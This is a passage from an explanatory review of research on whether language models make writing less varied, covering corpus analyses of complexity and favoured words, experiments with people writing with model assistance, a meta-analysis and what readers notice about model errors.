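Researchers have to compare many texts to detect sameness, because it leaves no single false detail to look up. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, work since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They scored texts for complexity by averaging five measures, including the variety of the vocabulary and the distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated the variance of the scores, which is low when the texts are similarly complex.

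One part of the study used models to rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts, all from before ChatGPT's release. The instructions were neutral, such as "Rephrase the following text". The table shows how the variance changed for two of the instructions, calculated from the published values.

| Model and instruction | Research abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
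| Gemini Pro, correct the grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, correct the grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3 70B, correct the grammar | +23% (not significant) | −24% |

Sourati and colleagues report significant reductions of 21% to 50%. Eleven of the 12 changes went in the same direction, though the exception, for Llama, shows that the effect isn't automatic. Because the researchers compared each text with its own rewritten version, the rewriting must have caused the change.

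Rewriting also hid clues about the authors. A program trained to guess congressional speakers' party from their speeches scored 0.66 on the originals and 0.59 on the rewritten versions, while random guessing would score 0.49. After a rewrite, the program mistook Republicans for Democrats more often than the reverse.

The experiment covers authors who accept a whole rewrite from a 2023 or 2024 model, but it doesn't show how many do so. Sourati and colleagues therefore also tracked the variance in published writing month by month from 2018 and used a detector to estimate the share of AI-written texts.

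| Texts | Variance before ChatGPT | At its release | Afterwards | Did the AI share help predict later changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,238 computer science abstracts | Falling | No clear change | Fell nearly three times as fast | Yes |
| 318,490 Reddit stories | No clear trend | No clear change | Fell | Yes |
| 379,583 local news articles | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Fell slowly | No |

All three series declined after November 2022, but the link to AI is weaker than in the experiment. The abstracts were already becoming more alike. The news articles changed abruptly when ChatGPT was released, before many reporters could have started using it, which suggests that something else happened at the news site. For Reddit, the prediction uses the AI share over the previous 20 months, but ChatGPT had been available for only 24 months when the data ended. Changes in who posts on a site, what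 they write about and what its moderators remove could also narrow the range of styles.

The detector adds to the uncertainty because it works best on text that a model wrote entirely and is less reliable on human drafts that a model has polished, which is the use the experiment imitated.

The two kinds of result also differ in size. Suppose a fifth of the authors on a site have a model rewrite their texts, and the variance among those texts falls by 25%. The variance across the whole site then falls by only 5%. If the rewritten texts also score half a standard deviation higher on average, the difference between the two groups adds variance, and the overall fall is only 1%. Average scores did rise after ChatGPT's release. A clear narrowing across a whole site would therefore require very widespread rewriting, a stronger effect than in most of the experiment, or another cause.

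### Favoured words in the news

Individual words are easier to trace than general complexity. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) began by identifying words that a model overuses. For each language, GPT-4.1-mini received the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and completed them, and Juzek compared its endings with the originals. In English, the verb "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones.

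Verbs with that meaning were among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, nouns for importance in 20, and adjectives for innovation in 18. Training may explain the overlap. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), Juzek and Ward had earlier concluded that preference training was the most likely source of such words in English. If most of that training is in English, the overused words in other languages should resemble translations of the English ones.

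Models only partly share these preferences. Juzek compared how strongly different models overused each English word. The rank correlation between GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku was 0.85, but with Gemini it was 0.46.

Juzek then counted how often the 20 words the model overused most in each language appeared in real news. Their frequency rose by an average of 15.1% between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, while the frequency of comparison words, which the model used about as often as people did, fell by 4.5%. The increase was 25.5% in English and 70.8% in German. For the top 50 words, the average increase was 9.9%.

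The favoured words became less common in eight languages, with falls of 33.2% in Persian, 29.9% in Japanese and 22.2% in Korean. The samples were so large that all 34 changes were statistically significant, so significance is little evidence of what caused them.

The collection's mix of news sources changed from year to year, and Juzek did not know where each sentence came from. A collection that gained business news, for example, might contain more words for innovation even if no journalist had changed style. The comparison words reduce this problem but don't remove it, since they may belong to different subjects from the favoured words. Some of the favoured words had also been slowly becoming more common before 2022.

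The average rise across so many languages still makes some influence from AI likely, but journalists need not have used chatbots themselves. Juzek suggests that people also pick up these words from reading AI-assisted text. Counting published words can't show whether a reporter pasted in "emphasize" or used it after seeing it more often.

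## Experiments with people who write with language models

Published text rarely shows whether the writer used a language model, but experimenters can randomly assign people to write with or without one. Any difference between the two groups' work is then due to either the model's help or chance. Some experiments also record every keystroke, so researchers can tell the model's sentences from the writer's own.

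### Better stories, less variety

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, ran the experiment whose design later studies followed. They asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned 95 people to write alone, 100 to a group that could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and 98 to a group that could ask for up to five. Of the people who could ask for ideas, 88% did so at least once. The software did not let them copy and paste the ideas.

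Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had used a model. Each rater read about six stories and scored them from 1 to 9. The novelty score was the average of ratings for how novel, original and rare a story seemed. The usefulness score was the average of ratings for how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book. The table shows the changes compared with people who worked alone.

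| Measure | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Rated novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Rated usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0 to 100) | +0.87 | +0.72 |
| Similarity to the model's idea (0 to 100) | +4.3 | +4.1 |

The gains went mainly to people who had scored low on an earlier creativity test, which asked for ten words as different as possible. When these writers could get up to five ideas from the model, the rated novelty of their stories rose by 10.7%, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

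The first similarity score compares a story's embedding with the average embedding of the group's other stories. The score rose by 0.87 points, about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among unaided stories. This comparison is rough because the range depends only on the two most extreme stories.

A made-up example shows how every story can improve while the collection narrows. Four people write about an adventure at sea, first alone and then with a model that suggests a hidden map:

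| Writer | Plot alone | Rating | Plot with the model | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A mutiny | 4 | A hidden map | 6 |
| B | A stranded whale | 5 | A hidden map | 6 |
| C | A smuggler's debt | 5 | A hidden map | 6 |
| D | A ship without a crew | 6 | A ship without a crew | 7 |

Every rating goes up, but the effective number of plots falls from 4 to 1.8. Someone who reads only A's story has no reason to mark it down for the map. Doshi and Hauser's raters saw two stories on each topic, so their novelty scores could hardly reflect how many other writers had used the same idea. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by asking the model, but the collection loses variety when everyone does.

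### Where the sameness comes from

*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) examined separately whether a model narrows each person's ideas and whether it gives different people the same ideas. The 33 participants had eight minutes per task to list ideas, such as ways to make a stuffed toy more fun to play with. They used ChatGPT 3.5 for half the tasks and Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with prompts such as "Turn it upside down", for the other half.

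Ideas written with ChatGPT were closer to the average of everyone's ideas (a distance of 0.24) than ideas written with the cards (0.28). But each person's own list was about as varied with either tool, and the ChatGPT lists were about 15% longer. The overlap was therefore between different people's lists, although people couldn't see each other's. The cards are meant to prompt unusual ideas, so they may have caused part of the gap, and the experiment had no condition without a tool to test this.

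Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. The writers worked alone on a third of the essays, with the base model GPT-3 on another third, and with InstructGPT, an assistant model post-trained on human feedback, on the rest. When working with a model, they could press Tab to see five possible continuations, and they accepted one about 70% of the time.

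| Measure | No model | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the essay that the model wrote | None | 36% | 32% |
| Overlap between essays' main points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct main points, as a share of all main points | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| Five-word phrases that repeated another | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.3% |

(Another model summarised each essay into main points. The overlap depends on the longest series of words that two summaries share in the same order, and the share of distinct points depends on how close two points must be to count as one.)

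GPT-3 and InstructGPT each supplied about a third of the text in the essays written with them, but only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. Its suggestions were also more like each other than GPT-3's were. According to the keystroke records, the text that people wrote themselves did not become more alike, so the added similarity came from the suggestions they accepted. This fits the comparisons of training stages in open models, which lost most of their variety in the stages after the base model.

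Padmakumar and He's main significance test understates the uncertainty in their results. It treats each essay's similarity score as an independent observation, although every score depends on the other essays in its group. Jo and Raghavan (2026) point out this problem in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* and correct for it in two larger experiments.

### Newer models and freer use

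Jo and Raghavan had 200 people write a short story and 400 write a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of them could chat freely with GPT5-Mini. Most of that half asked it for at least one complete draft (91% for stories and 83% for pitches), and its first drafts were very similar to one another. Many of the stories began with "I woke up".

People then changed the drafts a good deal. Measured by embedding similarity, the first drafts were on average 43% more alike than the texts people submitted. Even so, the submitted texts were significantly more alike than those written without the model in 19 of 28 comparisons, which applied seven embedding models to the same texts. In the stories, the difference in wording had almost vanished but the difference in embeddings remained, so people seem to have changed the phrasing more than the plot or style. They had also outlined their stories before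 they could use the model, so its influence isn't limited to supplying the first idea.

The experiment also varied what people earned a bonus for. Among people with the model, a bonus for originality instead of technical quality made the pitches more varied on six of the seven embedding measures. It had no significant effect on stories. The originality bonus slightly lowered technical quality, and the texts remained less varied than those of people without the model.

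People who wanted the originality bonus still consulted the model but used less of its text. In the pitches, the median share of three-word phrases that came from the model was 67% under the originality bonus and 87% under the quality bonus. In the story experiment, people who used little of the model's text produced stories about as varied as unaided ones. But those people chose how much to use, so they might have written unusual stories anyway.

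Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, tested a form of assistance that did not measurably reduce variety. 247 people each wrote two short essays with no assistant, with either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, or with both. The assistants gave brief comments instead of writing the text. When people had both, each assistant had its own role, such as raising counterarguments or checking the logic.

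The average similarity of ideas was 0.735 without an assistant, 0.748 with one and 0.737 with two. The rise with one assistant was statistically significant but small. Essay quality improved by 0.33 points with one assistant and 0.23 with two, on a five-point scale.

It is too early to conclude that a second model solves the problem. The difference between one assistant and two was not statistically significant (p = 0.065), and no group had two assistants with the same role. Since models from different companies often give similar answers, any benefit seems more likely to come from the separate roles than from the second model. People with two assistants were also more likely to report feeling overwhelmed or confused.

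### The size of the effect across studies

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. They found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives its size as d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores with and without AI follow bell curves of equal width, a random score from the AI group is higher than a random one from the other group about 59% of the time. With no effect it would be 50%.

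The effect was strongest when the task limited what counted as a sensible answer. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives the example of proposing improvements to public transport rather than listing creative uses for a paperclip. Similarly, Jo and Raghavan found that the overlap in wording survived people's edits in the camera pitches but not in the stories. The meta-analysis also found a small effect outside the laboratory, in comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. Those comparisons share the weaknesses of other studies of trends in published work, because no experimenter decided who used AI.

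Studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that don't, which can inflate the average effect across published studies. De Rooij and Biskjaer report that publication bias does not explain their result and that the result held up when they varied the analysis. That is reassuring, but checks for publication bias can easily miss it when there are only 19 studies.

### After people stop using the model

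In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students worked on creative tasks over seven days, either with ChatGPT or without it. The ChatGPT group did better while it had the model, but its advantage was gone when the students worked without it on day 7 and again on day 30. Their ideas remained more alike than those of the other group, which suggests that the sameness does not come only from accepting the model's suggestions.

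*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports a similar result. When a model gave people strategies for generating ideas, their sets of ideas were less varied, both while they had the strategies and afterwards. By contrast, Padmakumar and He found no change in the text that writers wrote themselves, but they measured only what people wrote while a model was helping them.

The meta-analysis also found signs of a lasting effect, but Dolan calls the conclusion tentative because it rests on few studies. The cause is also unclear. People might have learned a narrower way of thinking, or they might have just remembered the same suggestions. Giving participants unrelated tasks several months later would help distinguish these explanations.

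### How far the results carry over

Most of these tasks were very short. Kumar and colleagues limited each essay to five minutes, and Jo and Raghavan's story writers had about twenty. A novelist who works on a draft for a year has far more chances to accept or replace a model's suggestions. Doshi and Hauser expect that a three-sentence idea might matter less in a longer story.

Many participants were recruited and paid through online platforms and had little reason to care whether their work stood out. The originality bonus shows that motivation can matter. Recruiting online has also become harder. Kumar and colleagues had to exclude 172 of the 419 participants they recruited for the essays, and suspect that many were automated programs.

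The older experiments used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. The effect also appears with GPT5-Mini, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but the experiments differ too much in task and measure to show whether it has grown or shrunk.

Doshi and Hauser's experiment may exaggerate the effect because every idea on a given topic came from the same request to GPT-4. People ordinarily word their requests differently and add details of their own, but 31 people in Anderson and colleagues' experiment pasted the task straight into ChatGPT. Pupils with the same essay question might well do the same, so the experiments are probably a better guide to school essays than to personal letters.

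Another limit, raised in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), is that in most experiments a person is in charge and the model helps. Models now write some text mostly on their own, with a person stepping in at one stage, and the experiments' results may not apply to it.

### What readers notice

The writing experiments measured quality and similarity, not whether people would notice an invented name or reference. A second experiment by Kumar and colleagues comes closer to testing this, because some of its assistants were designed to make mistakes. The 315 participants solved mathematics problems, some of them with assistants based on GPT-5.2. One assistant, Alice, got the concepts right but made arithmetic mistakes. Another, Charlie, calculated correctly but sometimes misapplied the formulas.

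Participants knew about both weaknesses from the start, but they still rated Alice lower than Charlie on nearly all the qualities measured: competence, warmth, helpfulness and trustworthiness. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people judge an assistant by the errors they can see, and a wrong sum is easier to see than a misunderstood concept. The experiment doesn't prove this, because Alice always made the arithmetic mistakes and Charlie the conceptual ones, so their names or manner could have affected the ratings.

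If the explanation is right, fabrications would be hard to detect, because an invented article looks like a real one and would do little to lower a reader's trust until someone looked it up. Interview comments from Anderson and colleagues' participants, though not measurements of trust, also suggest that people may credit a model with accuracy for other reasons. Nine participants praised ChatGPT's speed and accuracy, and one said that it "gave me the right answers", although the tasks had no right answers.

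Readers change some judgements when they learn that a model helped the writer. After Doshi and Hauser revealed which writers had received ideas from GPT-4, raters judged those writers' claim to ownership of their stories to be at least 25% weaker. This result concerns credit and doesn't show whether the raters would also have doubted a factual claim.

None of these experiments measured whether fluent wording, a citation or agreement between several models makes people more likely to believe a false detail. In the mathematics experiment, the two error-prone assistants were designed to disagree, which gave participants a reason to check the answer. If two models invented the same detail, people would not have that warning. Researchers could show people a passage with one fabricated detail, vary whether a second model confirms it, and count how many people accept the detail and how many look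 it up. They could also vary whether the passage includes a citation and whether its wording is confident or hesitant, to measure the effect of each.
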